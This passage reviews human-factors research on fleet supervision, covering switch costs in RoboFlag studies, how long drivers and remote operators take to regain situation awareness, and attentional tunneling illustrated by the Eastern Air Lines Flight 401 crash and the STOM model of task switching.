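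In 2006, Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman applied the method to fleet supervision. Their participants supervised simulated robots in RoboFlag, a game of capture the flag. The researchers compared how long participants took to give a command when they repeated the same kind of move, such as an attack, and when they switched between attack and defence. Chen and colleagues report that switching slowed responses by several seconds.

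That is many times larger than a typical laboratory switch cost, and most of the difference probably has little to do with task sets. Rogers and Monsell's participants saw two characters, knew which rule applied and pressed one of two keys. A RoboFlag player has to look over the field, decide whether to attack or defend, choose a robot and give it an order through the interface.

Much of this work is divided unevenly between the two kinds of command. If a player decides to attack with three robots, the second and third orders count as repeats and can follow quickly because the player has already done the thinking. An order that begins a defence is likely to come after a fresh look at the field, and the time for that look is counted as part of the switch. Players also choose when to switch, and may do so at difficult moments, such as when an opponent is closing in on their flag. The extra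 seconds therefore include surveying and planning as well as what a psychologist would call switch cost. Some of that time is spent understanding a new scene, which can take much longer when the scene is a street full of cones.

### Why automation made switching slower

Chen and colleagues note that switching slowed players' responses most when automation was involved. Players could guide a robot by hand from one waypoint to the next, or start an automated play, a fixed sequence of actions that the robots carried out by themselves.

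One likely reason is that a play commits the robots to more than a waypoint does. A badly placed waypoint is easy to correct a moment later, but the wrong play can send robots on a long errand, so the choice deserves more thought. A player who has left the robots to run a play has also been less involved in their movements than one who has been placing them manually, and may need to find out where they are before changing the plan. The rules for choosing among plays may also make up a larger task set than the rule "click where the robot should go".

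Slower switching can still be worthwhile, because one play replaces several waypoints and the player gives fewer orders. In the same experiment, a flexible interface that let players choose between waypoints and plays shortened the missions despite the time lost to switching. This was an early delegation interface, in which the operator chooses how much work to hand over.

### What happens between one robot and the next

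Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman timed changes between attack and defence, not moves between robots. If a player sends robot 1 to attack and then robot 3 to attack, the second order counts as a repeat, even though the player had to find robot 3 and check its position. Time spent moving between units can be part of both repeat and switch times, and to the extent that it is, subtracting repeat times from switch times removes it. An operator with six delivery vehicles would spend that time at every change of vehicle.

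Switching between units may also make operators miss changes on the display, which timing their next command would not reveal. Chen and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which participants watched video from one aerial and one ground vehicle and had to report whenever the icon of a target they had already found jumped to a new place on the map. They missed most of these jumps. Misses were most frequent when the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed, but they also occurred while participants were shifting their attention between vehicles.

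### More robots, more switches

Squire and Parasuraman (2010), in *Effects of automation and task load on task switching during human supervision*, tested whether a larger team makes each switch harder. Participants again played a simulated game of capture the flag, supervising four or eight semi-autonomous robots with a low or high level of automation. They were faster when they repeated a task than when they chose to switch, and switching took longer with the high level of automation, as in the 2006 study. The number of robots did not affect the switch cost.

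This makes sense if the cost depends on the rules the operator has to change, because eight identical robots need the same rules as four. But it is only one comparison, and doubling a small team is weak evidence about a fleet of thirty. A larger fleet that also mixes drones with ground vehicles would add new rules as well as units.

Even if each switch takes the same extra time, an operator supervising more robots may have to switch more often. For illustration, suppose every robot needs two commands a minute, half of all commands are switches and the rest are repeats. If a repeat takes 1.9 seconds and a switch takes 4.6, each switch adds 2.7 seconds. Commands then take up about 26 seconds of each minute with four robots and about 52 with eight. The extra time due to switching doubles from about 11 seconds to about 22.

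Operators can reduce the number of switches by grouping similar jobs. If only two of the sixteen commands for eight robots were switches, the total would fall from 52 seconds to about 36. Some robots would wait longer, because the operator would skip them until reaching their kind of job.

Switching costs matter less in a slower fleet. With the same assumed times, an operator supervising six delivery vehicles that each stop once an hour would spend at most about 16 seconds an hour switching, compared with seven minutes interacting with the vehicles. The operator would gain much more from understanding each street faster than from switching faster.

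Having software choose the order of jobs for the operator has given disappointing results in experiments with several robots. *Task switching and single vs multiple alarms* describes two experiments in which people performed worse than predicted when the system directed their attention. One of them compared an open queue of robot failures with two fixed orders, shortest job first and first come, first served. In *Task switching and cognitively compatible guidance for control of multiple robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues (2014) reanalysed experiments in which advice on which robot to select did not improve performance, even though the recommended strategy was demonstrably better. They had earlier suggested that people may switch less well when they cannot choose when to switch.

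That idea is plausible but unproven. Laboratory participants show reliable switch costs even when they choose which of two tasks to do on each trial.

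## How long it takes to understand the unit in trouble

After opening vehicle 4's cameras, the operator took thirty seconds to understand the roadworks. Switch cost accounts for part of this time, but the operator probably spent most of it finding out what was happening in a street they had not been watching.

Some parts of the situation take the operator longer to understand than others. Within a second or two, the operator can see cones ahead of the vehicle. Working out where the trench ends and noticing the van behind takes several glances at different cameras. The operator has to watch an oncoming car for a while to judge whether it will arrive before vehicle 4 is through. The reason for the stop may take longest, because nothing in the picture shows that the vehicle's rules forbid it to cross the line. Researchers have measured fairly well how quickly operators pick up layout and speed,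 but they know much less about how quickly operators understand causes.

### First the layout, then the speeds

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 licensed drivers aged 20 to 31 animated clips of a three-lane motorway. The view was from a car in the middle lane, travelling at about 100 km/h with four or six other cars around it. Each clip lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. Participants then placed the cars they remembered from the clip's last moment on a plan of the road and marked each as slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed. Half the participants saw a longer version of each clip and half a shorter one with the same ending, so the researchers could compare viewing times for the same scene.

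Participants' memory for which lane the cars were in stopped improving after 3 seconds. Errors in the number of cars levelled off at about 7 seconds and errors in their positions at about 12. Errors in the cars' relative speed were still falling at 20 seconds, the longest clip. Participants may still have made errors after these measures levelled off, but the researchers could detect no further improvement.

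Eye movements suggest why participants worked out the cars' speeds last. For the first few seconds they divided their glances about equally between the road and the mirrors, then looked mostly at the road. Lu and colleagues infer that people must locate the cars before they can follow individual ones.

The speeds were also hard to tell apart. No car's speed differed from the participant's own by more than 2.5 metres per second, and some differed by half that. A car travelling 1.25 metres per second faster than the participant gains less than 4 metres in three seconds and 25 metres in twenty, so a short clip contained little evidence of its speed. An operator watching a car come towards vehicle 4 at 50 km/h would need much less time to judge its speed.

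People are poor judges of whether they have seen enough. Participants who said they had too little time did not rebuild the scenes significantly worse than the others. Asking control room operators how long they need may therefore produce misleading answers.

An emergency might have focused participants' attention, but none of these clips contained one. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, tested this by showing 32 participants clips, some of which had a stopped car in the lane ahead. Participants first chose whether to steer left, steer right, brake or do nothing, and then rebuilt the scene. The stopped car made little difference to their accuracy except in the one-second clips, where they remembered less, presumably because it kept them from looking in the mirror.

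How accurately participants rebuilt the scene was only weakly to moderately related to whether they had made the right decision. This makes it harder to determine when an operator knows enough, because a person can choose correctly with an incomplete picture of the scene or wrongly with a good one.

### Why there is no single recovery time

Suppose, for illustration, that an operator's knowledge of a feature of the scene rises from 0 towards 1 as A(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ), where t is the time since the operator opened the unit and τ is a constant that is larger for features that take longer to learn. Knowledge then reaches a criterion c at t = −τ ln(1 − c). The table uses invented values of τ for two features.

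| Criterion | Layout (τ = 4 s) | Relative speeds (τ = 10 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent of full knowledge | 2.8 s | 6.9 s |
| 80 percent | 6.4 s | 16.1 s |
| 95 percent | 12.0 s | 30.0 s |

The same operator looking at the same street counts as recovered after 3 seconds by one criterion and after 30 by another, so a reorientation time means little unless the researchers say which feature they tested and how well the operator had to know it.

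An operator's understanding of why a vehicle has stopped probably doesn't grow smoothly. It usually comes all at once, when they spot the cause, such as a solid lane line. The average over many operators would still look smooth because each spots the cause at a different time.

One way to avoid an arbitrary percentage is to compare drivers who have just taken over with drivers who were in control all along. Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016) did this in a driving simulator in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*. The automation handed back control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a place where a hazard might be hidden, such as a pedestrian about to step out, and eye tracking showed whether drivers anticipated it. Drivers in control throughout detected nearly 40 percent more hazards than those who had four seconds. Drivers taking over needed at least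 eight seconds to match them.

This criterion is demanding because a driver who looks towards a gap between parked vans before anybody appears has understood that the gap is dangerous, which is close to level 3 awareness (projection). The criterion also suits a fleet operator, who must not send vehicle 4 around the trench into the path of a worker.

Recovery time also varies. The eight-second figure comes from young drivers who had been busy with another task. Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016), in *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers*, found that more experienced drivers regained awareness sooner.

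### Taking the wheel before understanding the road

Most research on drivers who take over from automation uses a much easier criterion, take-over time, which usually runs from the car's request until the driver grabs the wheel or presses the brake. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 experiments found, as Lu and colleagues report, that take-over time depends on the urgency of the situation and the type of request, among other things. Some simulator studies have found averages of about one second in urgent situations.

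*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that average take-over times in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers tend to take longer when they are doing something else, especially if it is mentally demanding. Times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

The first response is only one step in taking over. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers looked away from their other task after about half a second, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, and checked the mirrors after about three seconds. Other simulator work suggests that drivers may need 20 or even 40 seconds before their control of the car is fully stable. They are steering for most of that time, so the figure reflects driving skill as well as understanding.

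Drivers who take over quickly may handle the car poorly. Gold and colleagues found that drivers with five seconds to avoid a collision braked and steered more abruptly than those with seven. In *Emergency, Automation Off*, Mok and colleagues (2015) had drivers watch a video until the car handed back control shortly before a hazard. Few drivers with two seconds' warning got past the hazard safely, while most with five or eight seconds did.

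Drivers may also respond early when they have plenty of time. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes a study of 97 people in driving simulators at two universities. The simulated car drove itself along a motorway for two to four minutes while they watched a film, played Tetris, read a magazine, did a puzzle, drank water, pretended to eat popcorn or, in some trials, did nothing else. It then prompted them to take over, either because roadworks were coming up or because congestion had cleared. They had 30 seconds, and the researchers told them to wait until they felt ready and safe.

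People who had been using a phone often kept using it as they began to drive, which shortened their take-over times but did not make the take-over safer. Drivers looked mainly at the road and the speedometer, and rarely at the mirrors. The researchers judged whether drivers had understood why the car had handed over by checking whether they then slowed down for the roadworks or sped up with the traffic. This tests comprehension better than checking for a hand on the wheel, although a driver could pass by copying the cars around them.

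Some drivers took more than ten seconds, the regulatory limit for the automated lane-keeping system that the study simulated. The slowest drivers matter more than the average for a safety limit like this. The average also matters when supervising a fleet, because it determines how much of each hour the operator spends reorienting.

### Starting with no knowledge of the street

A driver who has been reading a magazine still knows roughly where the car is and where it is going, and can feel it brake. A remote operator who answers a request for help may have none of this information. Clare Mutzenich, a psychologist at Royal Holloway, University of London, studied remote operators in this situation for a doctoral thesis.

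In the experiment closest to fleet supervision, Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, recruited 52 licensed drivers (average age 45) and analysed data from 47. They watched 60 silent 29-second videos, filmed in all directions from the roof of a parked car, of obstacles such as cones across a side road, closed gates, dead ends and objects in the road. Participants had to imagine that an automated vehicle had stopped there and asked for help. As soon as they knew the best direction, they pressed a key to send it straight on, left, right or into reverse.

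Participants watched half the videos on a monitor, where they dragged the picture with a mouse to look around, and half in a virtual reality headset, where they turned their heads. They took 5.81 seconds on average to decide with the monitor and 4.65 with the headset. About 92 percent of their decisions were correct with the monitor and about 96 percent with the headset.

The time also depended on the problem. Participants took about 25% longer with closed gates than with construction works, where workers often signalled which way to go. They took about 20% less time with an object in the road than with construction works. Deciding to reverse took them about 50% longer than deciding to go straight on, perhaps because they had to rule out every other direction first.

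Reorientation in a working control room is likely to take longer than five or six seconds. Mutzenich's participants knew that there were only four possible answers and that the vehicle was facing its intended direction of travel. They had practised on eight videos and had no other vehicles to think about, and they got slightly faster as the session went on.

Participants also needed to understand less. The vehicle would wait until it was safe to move, so they did not have to judge the speed of oncoming traffic. The right key for vehicle 4 would have been "straight on", because the instructions counted a brief move into the opposite lane as going forward. An operator might reach that answer in five seconds but need much longer to see where the trench ends and draw a path around it.

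### Causes and predictions can come early

People do not always work out layout, speed and cause in that order. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked ten drivers to watch eight videos of ordinary roads and say what was happening and what would happen next. The drivers mixed explanation and prediction instead of moving from one to the other.

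A larger study in Mutzenich's thesis supports this. Ninety-four drivers answered 48 questions about 16 road videos, and Mutzenich analysed which questions the same people tended to get right. The answers grouped mainly by subject, such as hazards or other road users, rather than by the three levels of perception, comprehension and projection. The sample was small for this kind of analysis, so the exact groups are uncertain.

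An operator who has seen many roadworks will probably guess why vehicle 4 stopped after seeing the first cone, before knowing how many cones there are. Guessing early is usually an advantage, but the guess can be wrong.

### Which extra information helped

Mutzenich used the same 16 videos and 94 drivers to test whether more information would improve awareness. Each driver watched videos with and without a rear view in the corner of the screen, and with and without sound. The drivers answered only about half the questions correctly. They did slightly but significantly worse with the rear view, and sound made no difference.

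This is weak evidence against rear cameras. None of the questions depended on the rear view, so it could only distract participants, and it covered part of the forward view. Vehicle 4's operator needs a rear camera to see the van pulling up behind. The result does suggest that showing operators a picture they don't need at that moment hinders them. The test of sound was also limited, because the microphone on the bonnet picked up wind noise and no question required listening.

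The headset did help in the other experiment. It may have saved time because turning the head is quicker than dragging a picture with a mouse, but many participants found it very uncomfortable. Its advantage is also not consistent across studies. Mutzenich describes a 2020 experiment by Georg and colleagues in which sharper video made people better at deciding whether a vehicle could continue, but a headset was not significantly better than a monitor.

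An operator can spend longer moving the cameras than thinking about the problem. According to Mutzenich, when a vehicle had a problem in early field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles, operators began by looking around with the cameras, even though the automatic panning took 18 seconds. A reorientation time measured on that system would mostly be panning time.

### Remote drivers of a real truck

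*Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024), a study by engineers at Newcastle University, included the request, the equipment and the responsibility for a real vehicle, all of which a video experiment leaves out. The remote drivers supervised a 40-tonne electric truck that drove itself between a logistics company and a car factory in north-east England, with a safety driver on board. At some points the remote driver had to make a "go" or "no go" decision, and at others the truck stopped and sent the remote driver a request to take control.

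The remote drivers watched the truck continuously in one condition and read from a tablet in the other. The researchers measured how long drivers took to make their first hand movement or spoken reply after receiving authorisation to deal with a request. This averaged 2.9 seconds for drivers who had been watching and 8.2 seconds for those who had been reading. The drivers who had been reading also reached their decisions 4.2 seconds later.

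Both times were measured from the authorisation, and reading delayed the first response by 5.3 seconds but the decision by only 4.2. If the measures cover the same requests, drivers who had been reading needed no extra time after their first response. They may have put down the tablet and studied the road before they moved or spoke. Drivers in a car often respond well before they understand the situation, but these drivers did not, perhaps because they were under less pressure to act at once.

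This is also the most direct evidence that monitoring shortens reorientation, but it comes from one truck, which a driver can watch all the time. An operator with six vehicles on a map has watched each of them only part of the time, so their reorientation time would probably fall between those of the two conditions.

In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Andersson and Othman (2026) studied operators who had two views of the same mission, one from a ground robot and one from a drone flying ahead to show what was coming. Thirty-three participants watched simulated transport runs. The drone's information could be out of date by the time the robot reached the same place. When the drone's information conflicted with the robot's sensors, participants intervened more often but did not take significantly longer to decide.

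This result is surprising because a conflict should take time to resolve. Participants may have used a simple rule, such as taking over whenever in doubt. Conflicts also occurred in half the runs, so participants had no reason to find them puzzling. People who drove often or had a good sense of direction took longest to decide, and they were also more confident in their judgment during conflicts. A longer decision time may therefore reflect more careful checking as well as slower understanding.

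### What carries over from drivers to operators

Some findings about drivers probably apply to remote operators because the findings depend on how people see and remember. For example, anyone has to find a car before judging its speed. Other activities delay both remote drivers and drivers in cars, and in both groups a person's first movement is a poor indicator of how much they have understood.

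The times themselves transfer less well. A car on a motorway covers about 28 metres a second, so its driver has to act quickly on whatever they know. The operator of Vehicle 4, which is standing still, can keep looking until they are satisfied. Operators should therefore take longer to reorient but make better decisions, at least until other vehicles start waiting. The 8-second figure from Samuel and colleagues also comes from people who knew they were about to drive, whereas an operator may only need to approve a route.

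The operator also has less information than a driver in the vehicle, because they cannot feel it brake and they see the street through cameras that somebody else positioned. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review article from Coventry University, argues that remote operation is fundamentally different from driving in the vehicle, partly because of connection delays and divided attention. These differences should lengthen reorientation. However, an operator who is already at the controls should save some time because they don't have to put away something like a magazine first.

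Figures for cars may be even less useful for other machines. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025) investigates whether the time needed to take control of a ship depends on experience at sea, traffic, weather and fatigue. A navigator has to predict much further ahead than a driver, because ships turn and stop slowly.

### What a fleet simulation records

Simulations with many units could show how reorientation time changes with fleet size, but they rarely isolate that time. Their logs record when an operator selects a unit and sends it a command, but not when the operator understands the problem.

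Vehicle 4's operator spent 30 seconds understanding the street and 40 seconds solving the problem. Another operator might take 50 seconds to understand the street and 20 to solve the problem, and the log would show the same 70 seconds of interaction. A faster tool for drawing paths would help Vehicle 4's operator much more than the other operator, who needs a clearer view of the street.

The time of the first command is an especially poor measure of how long operators take to understand the problem when they act early to learn from the result, for example by moving the vehicle forward half a metre to see the trench better. They issue their first command before they understand the problem, so they would wrongly appear to be the fastest in a log of command times.

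## Attentional tunneling on one unit while the rest go unwatched

The operator worked on vehicle 4 for 70 seconds while nobody watched the other five. This was reasonable if the street needed the operator's full attention and the other vehicles were probably fine, but it was attentional tunneling if the operator stayed longer than was justified, given the expected harm from neglecting the others.

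The definition comes from *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) and covers tunneling on a display, a task, or one explanation of a fault. Wickens reviewed evidence that conditions including lifelike three-dimensional displays, work on a fault, and too much trust in automation encourage tunneling. All three can apply to an operator studying a stuck vehicle's camera image while software manages the rest of the fleet.

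### What counts as tunneling

Wickens and Dixon (2002), in *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control*, had earlier set two conditions for attentional tunneling: the operator attends to only one task, and leaves the others unattended for longer than their importance allows.

Researchers can check the first condition from a log or a recording of the operator's gaze. For the second, they need a standard of good performance. To say that an operator should have looked at the map after twenty seconds, they have to estimate how often vehicles get stuck, how much harm a delay does and how long a look takes.

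Whether an operator is tunneling also depends on whose estimates are used. If the operator believes that a stuck vehicle always sounds an alarm, ignoring the map is sensible given that belief, but an investigator who knows the alarm was broken will probably call it tunneling. The definition doesn't specify whose estimates to use, and investigators usually make theirs after something has gone wrong.

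Justified concentration looks the same from outside. A surgeon who ignores a ringing telephone meets the first condition and not the second.

Stress can also narrow the visual field, so that people respond less to things at its edges. This limits where a person can see well at a given moment. An operator who is tunneling, by contrast, may switch between vehicle 4's front, side and rear cameras without ever returning to the map.

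People can also miss something while looking straight at it. Kennedy (2021), in a doctoral dissertation, defines inattentional blindness as failing to notice a clearly visible but unexpected event while attention is elsewhere. Change blindness is the related failure to notice that something has changed. An operator who checks the map every ten seconds but overlooks an amber marker each time is already dividing their time sensibly, so better timing would not help.

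### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On the night of December 29, 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 with 176 people on board was approaching Miami. When the pilots lowered the landing gear, the green light for the nose wheel did not come on. They broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the Everglades with the autopilot on while they looked into the problem. The times below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973).

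- 23:37:08. The captain tells the second officer to go below the flight deck and check the nose gear by eye.
- 23:38:56. The captain and first officer begin a two-minute discussion of the light's lens, which the first officer has jammed while trying to put it back.
- 23:39:32. The first of several reductions in engine power starts the final descent.
- 23:40:38. A half-second chime signals that the aircraft is 250 feet from its selected altitude. Nobody mentions it.
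- 23:42:05. The first officer says that they have done something to the altitude.
- 23:42:12. The aircraft hits the ground.

The crash killed 101 people, including two who died of their injuries more than a week later. Investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft before impact except that both bulbs in the nose gear light had burned out.

The crew fits both parts of the definition. All three were preoccupied with the nose gear, and a maintenance specialist riding in the cockpit had joined them. The captain divided his attention between helping with the lens and giving orders about other ways to check the same gear. A glance at an altimeter would have taken about a second, and the nose gear posed no danger while the aircraft stayed in the air.

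The pilots probably thought the autopilot was holding their altitude. It was instead holding the aircraft's pitch, which light pressure on the control wheel could change, and the crew did not know how little pressure was needed. If they trusted the autopilot, neglecting the altimeter would have seemed to carry little risk. The NTSB did not accept this as an excuse, because good practice required one pilot to monitor the flight at all times and the captain had not made sure that anybody was doing so. Such a rule protects crews whose beliefs are wrong, so a mistaken belief seems a poor reason to waive it.

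A post-mortem examination found a tumor in the captain's skull that could have reduced his peripheral vision and kept him from noticing the altimeter move while he watched the lens. His family and fellow pilots had seen no sign of vision loss, and the NTSB ruled it out as a cause. It also would not explain why the first officer missed the descent.

About half a minute before the crash, a Miami controller saw an altitude of 900 feet beside the flight on his radar and asked the crew how things were coming along. They replied that they wanted to turn back. The controller knew that the display could show wrong altitudes for up to three radar sweeps, so he was not alarmed and went back to the five other flights he was handling.

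This controller had six aircraft, the same number of units as the operator in the example, but he did not tunnel. He moved on after one short exchange, when he might have learned that the reading was real by checking the same number again. A fleet operator can therefore fail by leaving a unit too early as well as by staying too long. Advice to keep switching reduces the risk of staying too long but increases the risk of leaving too early.

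### Missed events in simulators

Much of the experimental evidence also comes from cockpits. A head-up display projects flight information onto glass in front of the pilot, so the pilot can read it while looking outside. In simulator experiments published in 1980 and 1994, people using such displays took longer to respond to unexpected obstructions on the runway than people who read the same information on a display lower down, even though the obstructions were almost directly behind the head-up symbols.

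Wickens and Amy Alexander reviewed later experiments of this kind in 2009. *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task* (Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues, 2024) reports their finding that pilots attending to a head-up display missed a significant proportion of outside events, such as an obstacle on the runway. In related work, researchers at NASA and the University of Illinois found more misses when a compelling three-dimensional display inside the cockpit attracted the pilots' attention.

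These experiments are hard to run well because an event can surprise each pilot only once. A study with twenty pilots may yield only twenty useful observations, so the miss rates are imprecise. The experiments also count missed events, which doesn't show how the pilots divided their time. A pilot who looks through the symbols at an obstructed runway and misses the obstruction may be experiencing inattentional blindness.

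Van der Burg and colleagues measured continuous performance instead. Eighteen military pilots in a fighter simulator used a stick to keep the wings level against constant disturbances. In some runs they also had to move their heads to keep a drifting cross inside a circle. The researchers counted how often a pilot pushed the stick the wrong way and made the tilt worse.

| Head-aiming task | Mean wrong-way errors |
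|---|---|
| None | 2.8 |
| Large circle (easy) | 3.9 |
| Small circle (hard) | 4.9 |

Errors rose by about 40 percent even with the large circle, although the pilots kept the cross inside it almost all the time. Extra clutter on the display made no difference. The researchers suggest that head aiming caused attentional tunneling. But the pilots were told to treat both tasks as equally important and kept doing both, so ordinary interference between the tasks would explain the errors equally well. The experiment shows that even an easy aiming task impairs flying, but not that the pilots gave aiming more attention than they should have.

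Two drone experiments come closer to fleet work. Wickens and Dixon had 18 student pilots fly one simulated drone through missions of 50 to 70 minutes. The pilots flew to targets, watched the ground for unexpected ones, and monitored four gauges whose bars occasionally drifted into a red zone. When they found a target, they circled it and zoomed in to inspect it. The tasks interfered considerably with one another. Presenting some of the information through sound instead of on the screen only partly reduced the interference, which suggests that manipulating the camera image took up much of the pilots' thinking as well as their visual attention.

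In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) had 24 pilots control one or two drones. The pilots did worse on all three tasks with two drones. Presenting information through speech or sounds reduced this loss, and pilots handled onboard failures especially well when they could hear about them while doing something else.

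Worse performance after adding a second drone is weak evidence of tunneling, since even a pilot who divides attention perfectly has less for each drone. Stronger evidence would be pilots staying on one drone when switching to the other would be a better use of their time. The 2009 experiment with the jumping map icons is suggestive because participants missed the most jumps while the stopped ground vehicle's status bar was flashing.

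### Why people stay

The flashing bar probably draws the operator's attention to a troubled unit. Designers usually make such a unit the most conspicuous thing on the display. Once the operator opens it, its camera views may fill the screen while the other units shrink to markers.

Operators have other reasons to stay with one vehicle. By the time they understand vehicle 4's street, they are keeping the trench, the oncoming car and half a plan in mind. If they left, they would lose some of this and have to rebuild it later, and they have more to lose when the problem is harder. They may also feel that they have put in too much work to stop, or that they are nearly finished, which is a dangerous belief when the problem keeps proving harder than expected.

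Switching also takes effort, and people avoid effort more when they are already working hard. In *Discrete task switching in overload*, Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015) cite an experiment in which bilingual people could choose which language to speak. Those fluent in both languages switched on 35 percent of occasions, and those more dominant in English on 24 percent. If switching draws on limited capacity, an overloaded operator will switch less often just when more units need attention. Wickens and colleagues suggest that switching less may lead to tunneling in extreme cases, as when operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 became so absorbed in diagnosing a fault that they missed a critical indicator.

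An operator may even tunnel on advice meant to help them manage the fleet. Some of Cummings and Mitchell's participants tunneled on a display that recommended changes to their schedule.

### A model of the decision to switch

The 2015 paper combined several of these influences in the strategic task overload management (STOM) model. It applies when an operator has too much to do and cannot do two of the tasks at once. The model treats the work as a series of decisions to either continue the current task or switch to a waiting one.

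The starting odds are about 60 to 40 in favour of staying on the current task. A waiting task is more attractive if it is easy, interesting, conspicuous or important. The current task is also harder to leave if it is interesting or important. In this first version of the model, the difficulty of the current task had no effect because too few experiments had tested it.

The 60 percent figure comes from 25 estimates in earlier experiments, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 58 to 62 percent. In many of these experiments, people were told to do two simple tasks equally often and in random order. Somebody following those instructions perfectly would stay on the same task half the time. In eleven experiments, people also preferred the easier task, choosing it about 63 percent of the time.

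This mild reluctance to switch cannot produce tunneling on its own. The suggested interval between decisions is about 0.7 seconds, the shortest time that pilots spent on any task in an earlier flight simulation. With a 60 percent chance of staying each time, the average stay would be 2.5 decisions, or less than two seconds. For the average stay to reach a minute, the chance of staying would have to be nearly 99 percent at each decision. So either operators must have a very strong preference for staying with the troubled unit, or people absorbed in a problem rarely consider leaving it. The second seems more likely for the crew of Flight 401.

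Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg (2016), in *The role of time on task in multi-task management*, also connect extreme reluctance to switch tasks with tunneling. They set out to test a theory that this reluctance fades the longer people spend on a task. If it always did, tunneling would end on its own, though perhaps too late to help.

Tests have supported some parts of the model but not others. In *Workload overload modeling* (Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg, 2014), participants switched freely among four tasks loosely based on a pilot's work, such as tracking a target and answering radio calls. They switched less when the tasks were difficult. Easy tasks attracted them most, and importance mattered little. A later replication with eye tracking also found that difficulty had an effect and importance had little or none. If operators behave the same way, telling them that the vehicle outside the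 school has priority will not be enough to make them go to it first.

Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues ran a more realistic test, using two jobs that an astronaut might do, in *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*. More than fifty students moved a simulated robotic arm, either by hand or with an autopilot, while looking after a spacecraft's life-support system. They had to stop the arm whenever the other job needed more than a glance. A decision aid helped them repair life-support faults in six trials and then, without warning, failed to appear in the seventh. A head tracker recorded which job they were facing.

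Participants gave more attention to whichever job was harder, although the researchers had told them all that both jobs were equally important. Those with the autopilot faced the life-support display 73 percent of the time while repairing a fault with the aid, and 83 percent without it.

The model accounted for 96 percent of the variation in attention, but only after the researchers changed it to suit the results. They dropped importance from the formula and assumed that difficulty increases attention, whereas the original formula assumed that it reduces attention. They also had only eight averages to fit and had to infer some of the ratings. A good fit under those conditions is much weaker evidence than a correct prediction. The 83 percent figure does not demonstrate tunneling either, because a fault that is harder to repair needs more time.

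The revised idea is that people avoid starting difficult tasks but are slow to leave them. *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues, 2016) also includes this idea. It is plausible for a fleet operator, who might put off switching to a vehicle on a complicated street, handle two easy address queries first, and then stay with that vehicle too long. *The Status of the Strategic Task Overload Model (STOM)* (Wickens and Gutzwiller, 2017) describes the model as unfinished, with both supporting evidence and new uncertainties accumulating.

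### The cost of another minute

Suppose that each unit needs help once every 300 seconds on average, at random and independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n other units will need help while the operator spends t seconds on the current one is

P = 1 − e^(−nt/300).

With five other units and 60 seconds, nt/300 is 1 and the chance is about 63 percent. With eleven other units, the chance rises to about 89 percent.

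The chance that another unit gets stuck understates the harm of a long stay, because a unit that gets stuck early waits for the rest of the stay. If all n other units were fine at the start of a stay of t seconds, their total waiting time by the end averages n[t − 300(1 − e^(−t/300))] seconds.

| Time on one unit | Chance that one of 5 others needs help | Total waiting, 5 others | Chance that one of 11 others needs help | Total waiting, 11 others |
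|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 15% | 1 s | 31% | 2 s |
| 30 s | 39% | 7 s | 67% | 16 s |
| 60 s | 63% | 28 s | 89% | 62 s |
| 120 s | 86% | 105 s | 99% | 232 s |

When an operator stays on one unit for two minutes instead of one, the total time the other units spend waiting nearly quadruples. More units get stuck during the second minute, and those that got stuck during the first wait through all of it.

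Spending a minute on one vehicle is far less risky in a quieter fleet. The six delivery vehicles each stop about once an hour, so the chance that one of the other five stops during any given minute is about 8 percent. This estimate assumes that stops are independent, which is not always true. If vehicle 4 stopped because of an error in the fleet's shared map, or because heavy rain had blinded its sensors, other vehicles may soon stop for the same reason.

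### When staying is right

An operator is not necessarily wrong to stay with one unit while another waits. One of them has to wait, and it should be the one that the delay would harm less.

Suppose the operator has 40 seconds of work left on vehicle 4 when vehicle 6 stops. Vehicle 6 needs 30 seconds of help, and an operator who leaves vehicle 4 will need 10 extra seconds to find their place on returning. Leaving now saves vehicle 6 a 40-second wait but delays vehicle 4 by 40 seconds. If a second of delay is equally harmful for both vehicles, the choice makes no difference.

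More generally, leaving is better when

Switching to a waiting unit before finishing with the current one does less harm when the harm from delaying the waiting unit exceeds the harm from interrupting the current one. The harm from delay is the harm per second to the waiting unit multiplied by the time left on the current unit. The harm from interruption is the harm per second to the current unit multiplied by the sum of the time the waiting unit needs and the time the operator takes to regain awareness of the current unit's situation.

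If vehicle 4 is blocking an ambulance and vehicle 6 has pulled over safely, the operator should stay with vehicle 4. If vehicle 6 has stopped on a tram line, the operator should switch to it, even if vehicle 4's path is only half drawn. Staying also makes sense when the current job is nearly finished, or when the operator would need a long time to recall its details after returning.

Delivery vehicles can usually stop and wait, so an operator can more safely focus on one for a long time while the others go unwatched. A fixed-wing drone can only circle until its fuel runs low, so the harm from neglecting it may be close to nothing for an hour and then rise steeply.

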